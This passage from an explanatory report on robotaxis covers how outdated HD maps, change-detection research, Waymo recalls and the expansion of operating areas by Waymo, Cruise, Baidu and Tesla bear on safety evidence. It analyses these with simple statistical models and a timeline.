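| People stepping out away from crossings | Per 1,000 pedestrians passed | Warm weather, school holidays or a street event |
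| Other vehicles hitting the taxi from behind | Per million miles | Software that brakes harder or more often |

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month and records 5,000 close cut-ins. If these are independent, chance will rarely move the total by more than about 150, so a 10% rise would stand out within a month. The same fleet might have two rear-end crashes a month, or 24 a year, and chance could easily move the yearly total by ten. Crashes matter more, but cut-ins and step-outs would reveal a change much sooner. An operator could use either as a safety performance indicator.

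To rule out weather and traffic as causes, the operator can use the same recordings to see how people treat nearby human-driven cars, as Alhuraish and colleagues did. If close cut-ins increase in front of the taxis but not in front of other cars, something about the taxis is probably responsible. Comparing a district in its twelfth month of service with one in its first, on the same dates and with the same software, would help separate the effects of people learning about the taxis from those of software updates. The districts should be in the same city where possible, because driving habits differ between cities. Outside researchers can't easily do any of this, since US operators have to report crashes but not cut-ins or step-outs.

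## When the high-definition map no longer matches the road

Streets also change, even when road users behave as before. Most robotaxis use a high-definition (HD) map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs, signals and kerbs. This map goes out of date whenever a city repaints a lane or moves a crosswalk. For example, the river town's new bus lane is still missing from the taxis' map.

### What the map stores

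To map a new area, people drive sensor-equipped cars down every street while lidar, which measures distances with laser light, records the surroundings in three dimensions. Waymo processes these recordings into a map of lane lines, traffic signals, stop signs, crosswalks and speed limits, and tests it before sending it to the fleet (Waymo, 2020). The map also includes some local laws, such as the 10 mph limit for passing a stopped bus in San Francisco's Safety Zones.

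*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes maps from Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed. For each lane, the map stores the left and right boundaries, the colour and pattern of the paint, and links to the lanes before and after it. It also stores the outlines of crosswalks and the drivable area, and the height of the ground every 30 centimetres.

The car compares these features with what its sensors detect to work out its position, often to within centimetres. It also uses the map for things it can't see. When a Waymo approaches a junction, for example, the map can show that a car on the side street has a stop sign, so the Waymo can react early if that car is going too fast to stop. The sensors track moving objects, and their live data has to correct the map when the two disagree.

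It is difficult to decide how readily sensor data should override the map. Lambert and Hays warn that software that treats stored lanes as fixed can produce confident errors when the map is old. But if the software drops the map at every disagreement, it loses useful information when a lorry hides the road or snow covers the paint.

### Why the map is part of the domain

Developers have used mapped, geofenced areas as operational design domains (ODDs) since the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars. Waymo's California ODD likewise covers only mapped parts of the state. Lambert and Hays call constant checking of the map a clear requirement for Level 4, where no human is ready to take over.

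The geofence is a boundary defined by coordinates, so it doesn't change when a street inside it does. A taxi on the repainted high street is still inside the boundary, at a permitted speed and in permitted weather, but it no longer has the accurate map the engineers also relied on. An operator could make an accurate map a condition of its ODD, for instance by permitting only streets whose map a vehicle has confirmed in the past 30 days. Any other street would drop out of the domain until a car with a human driver had checked it. Quiet streets would keep dropping out, which is a real drawback, but the operator would know how much of its domain rested on old information.

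### From a repainted lane to a corrected map

The table follows the bus lane through a typical update.

| Stage | Source of delay | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The council repaints the lane | None | Old paint still shows through |
| A taxi detects the change | No taxi uses the street for days | A parked van hides the new paint |
| Other taxis or staff confirm it | The operator waits for more passes | Several taxis misread the same worn line |
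| Staff or software edit the map | Edits queue for a person to check | The new lane lacks its bus-only hours |
| The operator tests and releases the map | Cars receive it at different times | The edit breaks a link to the next street |

*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) identifies noise, sparse sampling and uneven sensor quality as problems throughout the crowdsourced mapping process. More detail makes the work harder because, as KIT's *Automatic Verification of High Precision Maps for Highly Automated Driving* points out, a map that stores more information goes out of date faster.

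A car can warn the rest of the fleet about a changed road long before anyone corrects the map. Waymo says a car that detects a change can reroute itself and alert the operations centre and the other cars in real time. Waymo then adds permanent changes, such as a new crosswalk, to the map through a mostly automated process, and its mapping team checks some of them. The warning can't help cars that reach the change before any car has detected it.

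Cities could tell operators about some changes in advance. Operators now also send information to cities. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) describes a pilot scheme for reporting potholes to city officials when the company's cars find them. But even when a city plans its roadworks centrally, it is hard to predict the day a crew will finish painting.

### How much of the map is out of date

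A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose each road segment changes r times a year on average, and a car checks it every T years. A change is equally likely to happen at any time between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. At any moment, the stale share of the map is therefore

stale share ≈ r × T / 2

as long as the result is small. With an invented rate of 0.2 changes a year and a check every 30 days (0.082 years), about 0.8% of segments are stale. A trip over 100 segments misses all of them with a probability of 0.992 to the power of 100, or about 44%, so it has about a 56% chance of meeting at least one.

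The trip figure assumes that segments go stale independently, but neighboring segments often change together, as when a crew resurfaces a whole avenue. If segments always changed in groups of ten, the same trip would cross ten groups and have only about an 8% chance of meeting a stale one, but an affected taxi would drive over ten stale segments in a row.

The model also assumes that every check succeeds and that the operator corrects the map at once. If a car notices two changes in three on each pass, the average time to detection doubles from 15 days to 30. Another 15 days for confirming, editing and releasing the change would bring the total to 45 days and the stale share to about 2.5%. If a busy fleet passed each street daily, the same detector would take a day on average. Almost all of the remaining delay would then come from the editing, so hiring more map editors would help far more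 than sending out more cars.

Lambert and Hays divided six American cities into squares 30 metres across and counted permanent changes to lanes and crosswalks over five months, in squares that Argo's cars had visited at least five times. About 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, but only 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. Pittsburgh's figure equals about 0.016 changes per square per year, so the invented rate of 0.2 would suit a segment roughly 370 metres long. Temporary changes, such as lanes closed for construction, are much more frequent. Lambert and Hays left them out because they expect the car to handle them by detecting cones and barriers as it drives.

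About one in every 18,124 squares that Argo's cars entered had changed. If a car drives 30 metres in each square, that is one encounter every 340 miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have about 3,000 encounters a month, most of them presumably harmless.

### Software that looks for changes

Pannen and colleagues developed two of the early methods for detecting map changes. Their 2019 method estimates the car's position once from satellite signals and the car's movement, and again from that movement and the lane lines and road edges its camera detects. If the map is right, the two estimates should agree. Their 2020 method divides the map into short stretches and combines evidence from a fleet. Each passing car produces a score for the chance that a stretch has changed, and once the combined probability crosses a threshold, the system orders an update of that stretch.

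Researchers had mostly tested methods for detecting map changes on a handful of recordings or on made-up changes. Lambert and Hays assembled 1,043 recordings averaging 54 seconds, more than 200 of which contain a real change. They kept the real changes for testing. For training, they used software to alter accurate maps in six ways, such as deleting a crosswalk or adding a bike lane.

Lambert and Hays's best model correctly identified 72% of real scenes with a visible change and 74% of scenes without one, for a mean of 73%. Guessing would score 50%. The same model had scored 84% on artificial changes, so a developer who tested only on those would have overestimated its accuracy on real ones. Lambert and Hays concluded that such models were still far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

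False alarms are a serious problem because real changes are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 26% of unchanged squares would raise about 4,700 false alarms for each changed square on the car's route. If the operator acted only after alarms on five passes in a row, it would wrongly flag about one unchanged square in 840, but it would miss four in five changes. A majority vote over many passes would improve both figures if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since worn paint that causes an error on one pass is likely to cause one on the next.

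In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) set a harder task, in which a model must use camera images to correct an outdated map. They tested a model on real changes from Lambert and Hays' recordings. The usual score for such maps is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the predicted lanes and crosswalks match the true ones more closely. The model scored 39.4 without the old map and 77.7 with it.

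A model can score well by copying the old map, because most of any street stays the same, so this apparently large improvement may not mean the model handles changes well. When Wild and colleagues scored unchanged and changed elements separately, a version of the model got 79.0 on the unchanged ones and 10.4 on the changed ones. It was 70.5% accurate at judging whether a scene contained a change, which is not clearly better than the result from four years earlier, although the two studies used different tests.

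Wild and colleagues made test results more trustworthy. A model trained on scripted changes, like those of Lambert and Hays, was 36.0 points less accurate on real changes than on its validation set. For a model trained on realistic changes drawn by hand, the drop was only 3.5 points.

*LoDA* (2026), the newest test dataset, covers more than paint. It compares lidar surveys of Subiaco, a suburb of Perth, Australia, from 2023 and 2025, and labels objects as added, removed, larger, smaller or unchanged. Because the surveys are two years apart, they can be used to test whether software finds a change, but not how soon after it happens. Companies may well do better than these academic models because they have far more data, but Waymo's account of its own change detection includes no scores.

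### Map errors and perception errors

Two Waymo recalls help distinguish map errors from errors in perception, the software's interpretation of what the sensors detect. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo driving through a Phoenix alley to collect a passenger pulled over and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. According to The Robot Report, the poles stood level with the road rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles.

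In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to occur together:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting it.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

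The map and the perception system were both wrong, and getting either one right would probably have prevented the collision. Waymo corrected both in all 672 vehicles. The last vehicle received the new map 16 days after the crash, on June 6, so even an urgent map correction can take more than two weeks.

The map was probably wrong from the start rather than out of date, because utility poles are seldom added or moved. Waymo reported that its update brought the map up to the company's own specifications near poles. If the alley had never changed, checking it more often would not have helped. Waymo needed to search the map for other poles with the same missing edge, and its update did cover such poles generally.

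The second recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles and concerned collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA had cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency of nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the cars detected the barriers or responded to them. The remedy was new software, with no change to the map. Even when a map shows a gate, the car needs its sensors to detect whether the gate is closed.

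Investigators can separate map errors from perception errors by asking whether a perfect map would have prevented the collision, and whether perfect perception would have. Either would have prevented the collision with the pole. Only better perception or a better response would have prevented a collision with a gate that opens and closes. The remedy doesn't always indicate the cause, since Waymo also used map changes to keep its cars away from floods, a problem that didn't come from a map error.

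### Driving with less of a map

Some developers avoid the problem by storing much less map data. Lambert and Hays cite a 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of artificial intelligence at Tesla, as an example of the search for alternatives to HD maps. A map-light car of the kind Tesla has pursued takes its route from an ordinary navigation map and uses its cameras to detect the lanes as it drives. Because it doesn't store lane markings, it cannot follow outdated ones from memory. The robotics company Nuro writes in *Exploring HD mapping that scales* that predicting the map live would need less labelled data in each new region and would probably cost less.

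Published models that draw maps as the car drives are improving quickly. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images to the car's own sensors, scored 84.9 mAP on nuScenes, a standard collection of driving recordings. But the training and test recordings in that version of nuScenes cover some of the same places, so a model can partly memorize the streets it is tested on. Satellite images, like stored maps, also go out of date.

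The test area measures 60 by 30 metres around the car, so it extends only about 30 metres ahead, which a car at 30 mph covers in just over two seconds. Gomez, Jaenal and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Vectorized Maps Beyond Vehicle View*, consider the range of live maps too short for safe planning and train a model to predict how the road continues. Such a prediction is most likely to be wrong where the layout is unusual, which is also where a driver would most want advance warning.

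| Situation | Map-reliant car | Map-light car |
|---|---|---|
| A repainted lane | May follow the old layout until it detects the change | Can follow the new paint on the first pass, if the paint is visible |
| A bend or a lorry hides the road | Knows the stored layout | Has to infer the layout or slow down |
| An unusual local rule | Can store it for that street | Has to read it from signs or learn it in training |
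| A new city | Needs a survey first | Can start sooner |
| A sensing error about the lanes | May notice a conflict with the map | Has no detailed map to compare |

A car without a detailed map needs its sensors to find the lanes as well as the traffic, so a weakness in them matters more. This makes Tesla's separate decision to use cameras instead of lidar and radar more consequential. Electrek (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that safety with "weak sensing" stops improving before it is good enough for full autonomy. Dolgov runs a competitor, and better software may prove him wrong.

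Many researchers now work on designs between the two. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarse and possibly outdated navigation map as a guide and suppresses the parts that conflict with the sensors. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a detailed map that passing cars build and correct. Each car sorts the stored features into those it can match and those that are outdated, and adds any new ones. It ignores the changed features when locating itself, and a cloud service merges the reports from many cars into the next version of the map.

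Du and colleagues suggest that this gives a vehicle two operational design domains. On an unmapped road, it would offer only basic functions, such as lane keeping and emergency braking. Level 4 driving would become possible after enough cars had driven the road and their combined map was good enough. The Level 4 domain would then grow street by street, although somebody would still have to decide how many passes are enough.

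A map-light operator has no such record. It can expand its geofence without a survey, so a larger service area is not evidence that anyone has examined the streets inside it.

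## How Waymo, Cruise, Baidu and Tesla enlarged their operating areas

An operator can enlarge its ODD without adding territory by starting to drive at night, in rain or on freeways, switching to a new model of car, or removing the safety operator. Opening the service to more riders puts more cars on the same streets but leaves the ODD unchanged. Waymo, Cruise, Baidu and Tesla have made these changes in different orders and at very different speeds.

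### Waymo's first five cities

Waymo began in the East Valley, a group of Phoenix suburbs with wide, straight roads and little rain. It accepted its first volunteer riders there in 2017 and offered driverless rides to the public in 2020, according to Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022). The crash records it published in October 2020 covered 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board but only about 65,000 driverless miles.

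San Francisco was a much bigger change because its streets are steep, crowded and often foggy. Waymo had been running cars there since 2019 to map the city and learn its traffic, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Brings Self-Driving Taxis to San Francisco*. When it began carrying selected residents in 2021, it put safety drivers behind the wheel, although its Phoenix service was already driverless. After six months it removed the driver, at first only for employees, whose driverless rides began on March 30, 2022.

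Waymo's *To our fellow San Franciscans* (2022) says the company made this decision after benchmarking the system against its own safety methods, but it gives no results. The changes it describes are mostly for comfort and convenience: smoother braking at four-way stops, adjustments for steep hills, and more pick-ups in parking lots.

Waymo then opened in Los Angeles, to invited riders in March 2024 and to everyone else that November. It opened in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June, both through Uber's app. These steps mainly enlarged the operating area, since the cars were already driving at all hours and in rain elsewhere.

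### Freeways

Waymo took much longer to add freeways than to add a city. Employees began taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix in January 2024. By then the company had driven millions of freeway miles in cars and heavy trucks with a specialist on board, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). Public freeway rides began 22 months later, on November 12, 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

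Expanding onto freeways changes both the road type and the speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs almost five times the braking distance of one at 30 mph. Stopping in the lane is also much riskier than on a city street. Dangerous events are rarer per mile on freeways, so a developer has to drive more miles to observe them.

Waymo at first offered freeway rides only to riders who had opted in to new features, but the service ran 24 hours a day from the start, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The same day, the company extended its Bay Area service to San Jose and its airport. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites "real-world performance and millions of miles logged on freeways" as the basis for both steps, but gives no crash rate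 for those miles. A year later, Waymo's cars were no longer driving on freeways.

### The launch routine

Waymo now uses much the same routine in each new city:

1. People drive sensor-equipped cars around the city to map it.
2. The cars drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo compares their performance with a baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary.
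3. The specialist leaves the car, and employees take driverless rides.
4. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list, in batches.
5. Anyone with the app can ride.
6. Waymo enlarges the area and adds destinations such as airports.

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes the first stage in Sacramento, where the company began driving manually in February 2026. The comparison in the second stage comes from Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which calls the baseline "proven" but does not say what it is or how closely the cars must match it.

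A gradual increase in riders limits how many people a hidden flaw can affect. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 trips, employees taking 500 trips a week for ten weeks have only about a 39% chance of encountering it. At 10,000 public trips a week, it would appear about once a week. Employee trips can therefore reveal common faults, but Waymo will usually discover rarer ones while carrying paying passengers.

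Waymo also returns to an earlier stage when it adds a new attribute, even in a city that is already open. When it opened Dallas to everyone on August 4, 2026, it was still preparing to test driverless freeway rides there, which it called the last step before offering those routes to the public. In July it had also begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. A city can therefore be at the fifth stage for ordinary streets and the third for freeways. This is sensible because it keeps Waymo from relying on its record with one attribute when it adds another.

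### How far the interval has shortened

The time from first driving in a city to the first driverless rides has fallen from more than two years to less than one. The table uses the start dates usually given for each city.

| City | First driving | First driverless rides, for employees | Interval | First public driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | March 2022 | 27–39 months | August 2023, with fares |
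| Denver | September 2025 | July or August 2026 | 10–11 months | September 1, 2026 |
| San Diego | November 2025 | July or August 2026 | 8–10 months | September 1, 2026 |
| Las Vegas | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | September 14, 2026 |

Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, reports that Waymo started in Las Vegas and San Diego on November 3, 2025. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reports that driverless rides for employees began in Las Vegas on July 8 and were due to begin in the other cities in the following weeks.

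The start dates depend on what counts as the start. Waymo had announced test trips to Las Vegas and San Diego in January 2025, and counting from then would roughly double the interval for Las Vegas. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had driven in San Francisco long before 2019. The table omits Austin and Los Angeles because Waymo or Google had tested in both cities years before preparing a service there.

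Even so, Waymo's expansion has sped up. Waymo attributes this to software that generalises from one city to another, but it may also have become better at organising depots, staff and maps, or more willing to accept risk. The dates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A shorter period with specialists in the cars also covers less of the local year's weather. Las Vegas gets most of its flash floods between July and September. The specialists were in the cars from November to July, so employees were riding without them during the next flood season. In Denver the specialists were there for a full winter, but the public service opened in September, before its first snow. Waymo had chosen Denver partly for its cold weather, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), and Quartz (2026) reports that the company had prepared the software for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and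 New York. The first winter of driverless operation in Denver would still be a separate expansion step, although it requires no new launch or map.

### Waymo's expansion in 2026

On November 18, 2025, Waymo removed the specialists from its cars in Miami. It planned to do the same within weeks in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*). On February 24, 2026, it admitted its first public riders in those four cities, the first time it had opened four cities at once. KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026) reports that the launch followed several months of testing and that Houston began with dozens of cars.

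Small fleets kept exposure low in each city, but launching four services at once gives a company less time to learn from one before starting the next. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) stated that its technology could handle conditions from bright sun to "sudden downpours" and freezing temperatures. Less than six weeks later, the first Waymo got stuck in high water in San Antonio.

Waymo opened its Nashville service to invited riders in April and to everyone on June 25. It took its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, bringing the total to 14 cities, Holt (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. Las Vegas followed on September 14.

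Some of these launches also involved a new vehicle. The Ojai, an electric van built by the Chinese carmaker Geely, uses Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the older Jaguar cars use the fifth. A different vehicle can change where the sensors sit, what they can detect and how the brakes respond, so evidence from the Jaguar does not automatically apply to the Ojai. Waymo carried its first public riders in the Ojai in May. By August 19 the van was available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Las Vegas then became the first city with a fleet made up mainly of Ojais (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*). Waymo had already carried the public in the van on streets it knew well before making it the main vehicle in a new city.

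The invitation stage has shortened too. It lasted 161 days in Dallas and 177 in Houston, and the service in each city had carried at least 100,000 riders by the end of it. It lasted 232 days in San Antonio, including the suspension after the floods, but only 43 days each in San Diego and Tampa. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa all opened to everyone on October 14.

Less than two weeks later, on October 27, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets over the following week. The Los Angeles service gained the coast down to Torrance, and the Nashville service extended further south. Coverage on the east side of Orlando nearly doubled, and the Bay Area service grew at its southern end. San Diego's area extended north to La Jolla and grew by 80%, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026). The San Diego service had taken its first public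 rider about two months earlier.

These additions changed little besides the area, so they are the simplest kind of step to evaluate. New streets can still bring new conditions, such as beach traffic in Los Angeles. Waymo's announcement listed the new destinations but gave no figures for test driving on the added streets. Waymo's safety analysis from the previous month, the source of its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, covered 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It included only two of the five enlarged markets.

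By then Waymo had also announced services in Madrid and in Toronto, where it hoped to carry its first riders in 2028.

### Cruise

Cruise began with a narrower domain than Waymo's and relaxed several of its limits at once. In June 2022 it received permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The permit covered up to 30 cars on certain streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. Members of the public had been riding free since February.

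The cars were limited to driving between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. because there is less traffic then and a stalled car blocks fewer people. Night driving is harder than day driving in some ways, since cameras have less light and a larger share of the people on the street have been drinking. Even millions of miles at night would provide little evidence about how the cars would handle school crossings, delivery vans double-parked outside shops and rush-hour queues, which are rare at those hours.

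Cruise then lengthened its hours, raised its top speed to 35 mph and extended its service across San Francisco. It opened the wider domain to employees before the public. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for rides anywhere in the city at any time of day.

Meanwhile Cruise was entering other cities. In September 2022 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that it would start service in Phoenix and Austin within about 90 days, and both services opened to a small number of riders that December. Houston followed in October 2023. By then Cruise was also testing or preparing to test in many other cities, including Dallas, Miami, Nashville and Atlanta.

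In April 2023 Cruise published a comparison of its first million driverless miles with human driving and reported about half as many collisions. Cruise drove nearly all of those miles in San Francisco, and many of them at night, the hours it had started with. The comparison was therefore much weaker evidence of how safe its cars were in daytime traffic or in Houston.

Cruise's expansion ended after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The crash happened in San Francisco, where Cruise's cars had the most experience, so it isn't evidence that the software was unready for other cities. The rapid entry into those cities may still have stretched the company's staff and attention.

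### Baidu's Apollo Go

Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs its robotaxis under the name Apollo Go. It began public trials in Changsha, Cangzhou and Beijing in 2020, with a safety driver at the wheel. In April 2022 Beijing allowed it to leave the driver's seat empty, as long as an employee sat in the front passenger seat. This intermediate stage tests the system without a driver at the controls, while the employee can still stop the car.

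That August, Baidu received permission to charge for rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, with five cars in each city. The Wuhan zone covered 13 square kilometres of an economic development district, and the cars ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Baidu began in daylight and Cruise at night, although both were trying to start with the easier conditions. The choice depends on whether a developer is more worried about dense traffic or poor light, and there is a good case for each.

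In December 2022, Baidu extended its service hours in Wuhan to run from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. In 2023 it added trips to the city's airport, which put its cars on faster roads. In 2024 the cars began crossing the Yangtze bridges, some started running 24 hours a day, and Baidu added a new vehicle, the RT6, to the fleet. By the middle of that year, Baidu's Apollo Go service had several hundred cars in Wuhan. Over about two years, Baidu had changed the service's area, hours, road types, speeds and vehicle models in one city.

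In early 2025 Baidu reported that all its operations in mainland China were driverless. Outside the mainland, Baidu returned to earlier stages. Hong Kong licensed a trial on North Lantau, near the airport, from December 2024, with a backup operator in the car. Traffic there drives on the left, so turns and roundabouts mirror those the software had learned on the mainland. In 2025 Baidu agreed to bring cars to Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and that November Abu Dhabi granted it and a local partner a permit for commercial driverless service. Public rides followed early in 2026. Baidu also announced plans with partners in Switzerland, Germany and Britain.

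By October 2025 Apollo Go was operating or testing in 22 cities, and it completed 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of that year. These totals make it one of the two largest robotaxi services, but they don't show how safe its cars are. Determining whether they crashed less often than human drivers in Wuhan would require crash counts, driverless mileage and a local benchmark for the same roads.

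### Tesla

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 20 cars and enlarged the operating area in July, less than a month after opening. In September, Fortune (2025) reported that a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat. According to InsideEVs, Tesla was still operating only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area in November, with a safety monitor in its cars in both places.

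Tesla's most important change in supervision came in January 2026, when it began offering the public rides without a monitor in Austin. It seems to have made this change car by car. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet now appeared to be operating without supervision.

Tesla's operating area grew faster than its fleet. The company launched in Dallas and Houston in April and covered the whole Austin metropolitan area by early June, when it had only about 20 cars running without human monitors, according to the Chinese business reporter 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. Texas had registered 42 robotaxis for Tesla and 577 for Waymo. Tesla had also withdrawn 158 cars with safety staff from the Bay Area. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said the company was waiting for a new version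 of its software before adding many more cars.

Keeping the fleet small limits how many people a fault can hurt, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each rider, which depends on whether the software can handle the street the car is on. It also slows the gathering of evidence. On October 26, Tesla enlarged its Houston area from 25 square miles to about ten times that size, stretching from the north-western suburbs to the city centre. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, cites a count of 34 driverless cars, or about one for every seven square miles. The same number of cars spread over ten times the area will, on average, drive each street a tenth as often.

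Tesla opened in Miami by July and in Orlando and Tampa later that month. On November 2, Fort Worth became the seventh city where it carried riders without a monitor in the car, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Public riders there had no monitor from the first day, though Tesla may have tested in the city with staff on board beforehand.

Tesla has mainly reported mileage. On September 3 it announced one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla drove more than 60% of those miles in about the last six weeks. By June, Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, enough to cover Tesla's unsupervised total in less than two days.

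Tesla's Austin fleet had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, two of them with minor injuries, and a monitor was in the car each time. The monitors may have prevented other crashes, and a few of the 17 might have been worse without them. This makes the record hard to apply to the expansion since April, which has been unsupervised.

### One change at a time, or several

When an operator changes only one attribute and performance gets worse, it knows which change to investigate first. Suppose the river-town operator opens the 50 mph road across the bridge, introduces a new van and removes its safety drivers, all on the same day. In the following month, hard braking rises from 10 to 16 times per 1,000 miles. Any one of the three changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible. If the operator had waited a month between changes, it could have matched each rise to a change,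 provided that the weather and traffic stayed much the same.

This approach is slower. An operator that makes five changes and spends three months on each needs 15 months to do what it could otherwise have done in three. If its cars are safer than human drivers, some people will also suffer injuries during the delay that the cars would have prevented.

An operator can save some of that time and still tell the causes apart. The river-town company could run old and new vans on both the old streets and the new road, with and without safety drivers. It would then have eight groups and could judge the new van by comparing all the new vans with all the old ones. Waymo had the chance to do something similar with the Ojai, which ran on the same San Francisco streets as its Jaguars before it became the main vehicle in Las Vegas. Tesla could have compared monitored and unmonitored cars in Austin during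 the months when it seems to have had both. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of the vehicle or the monitoring unless the operator assigned cars to streets and hours at random.

Changing one attribute at a time also has a weakness, because each step can double the number of combinations of conditions a service must handle. A service that starts on dry city streets by day has one combination. Adding night gives it two, adding rain gives it four, and adding freeways gives it eight. The freeway step adds four combinations at once, including a wet freeway at night, and an operator that tests freeways only on dry afternoons leaves three of them untested. If every step doubles the total, the tenth adds 512 combinations. Later steps should therefore need more testing than earlier ones, unless experience with the separate conditions carries over to their combinations.

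None of the four companies always made one change at a time. Waymo came closest when it added area in October 2026. It also introduced freeways and vehicles in stages, more carefully than the launch dates alone suggest. Baidu spent about two years widening its Wuhan service before it sent driverless cars abroad. Cruise extended its hours, speed and area in San Francisco while opening elsewhere. Tesla, with a very small fleet, enlarged its area and removed its monitors within the same year.

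How the companies fared is a poor basis for ranking the two approaches, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo and Tesla rely on different sensors and maps. Waymo also had years of road experience before Cruise carried its first paying rider. Baidu works under different regulators and in different traffic, and its crashes in China do not appear in the American federal reports. Companies also choose their own steps, so one may expand slowly because its managers are careful or because its software is weak. With so many differences among only four companies, it is unclear how much the order of their steps affected the outcome.

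A fairer test would use one company and one version of its software. For example, when Waymo prepared four cities for February 2026, it could have opened two of them, chosen at random, and the other two three months later, using the same measures in all four. That would have shown whether opening early exposed problems that more supervised driving would have caught. The cities would still differ, and four is a small number, but Waymo would have learned more than by opening all four on the same day.

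### Timeline of expansion steps

The last column gives the main evidence that each company made public at about the time of the step.

| Date | Operator and step | Main attributes changed | Disclosed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Waymo: driverless rides for the public in suburban Phoenix | Public access | Crash records, including about 65,000 driverless miles |
| March 2022 | Waymo: driverless employee rides in San Francisco | Supervision, in a new city | Statement that it had benchmarked performance |
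| June 2022 | Cruise: paid night rides in San Francisco | Public access | Permit terms |
| August 2022 | Baidu: paid daytime rides without staff in Wuhan and Chongqing | Supervision | Total test mileage |
| December 2022 | Cruise: Austin and Phoenix | Area | Driving experience, mostly from San Francisco |
| August 2023 | Cruise: paid rides at all hours across San Francisco | Hours, area, speed | Crash comparison over its first million driverless miles |
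| 2023–2024 | Baidu: airport, bridges, longer hours and a new vehicle in Wuhan | Area, road type, speed, hours, vehicle model | Ride and mileage totals |
| March 2024 – June 2025 | Waymo: Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta | Area | Crash comparisons from earlier cities |
| June 2025 | Tesla: Austin with monitors | First service | Crash reports to NHTSA after launch |
| November 2025 | Waymo: public freeway rides, and service to San Jose | Road type, speed, area | "Millions" of freeway miles, without a crash rate |
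| Early 2026 | Baidu: public driverless rides in Abu Dhabi | Area, supervision | Ride and mileage totals |
| January 2026 | Tesla: first public rides without monitors in Austin | Supervision | Crash reports from monitored cars |
| February 2026 | Waymo: Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | Area | Crash comparison over 127 million miles in other cities |
| April–July 2026 | Tesla: Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa | Area | 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July |
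| April–September 2026 | Waymo: Nashville, Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas | Area, and vehicle model in some cities | Claim of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, from other cities |
| October 26, 2026 | Tesla: Houston area enlarged about tenfold | Area | One million unsupervised miles, announced in September |
| October 27, 2026 | Waymo: nearly 250 square miles added in five markets | Area | Crash comparison over 270 million miles, including two of the five markets |
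| November 2, 2026 | Tesla: Fort Worth | Area | The same one-million-mile total |

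## How much evidence should come before each expansion

The evidence for the launches in the timeline was mostly mileage totals and crash comparisons from other cities. An operator needs more miles to assess rarer harms, and no test programme could drive enough to assess the risk of death.

### The rule of three

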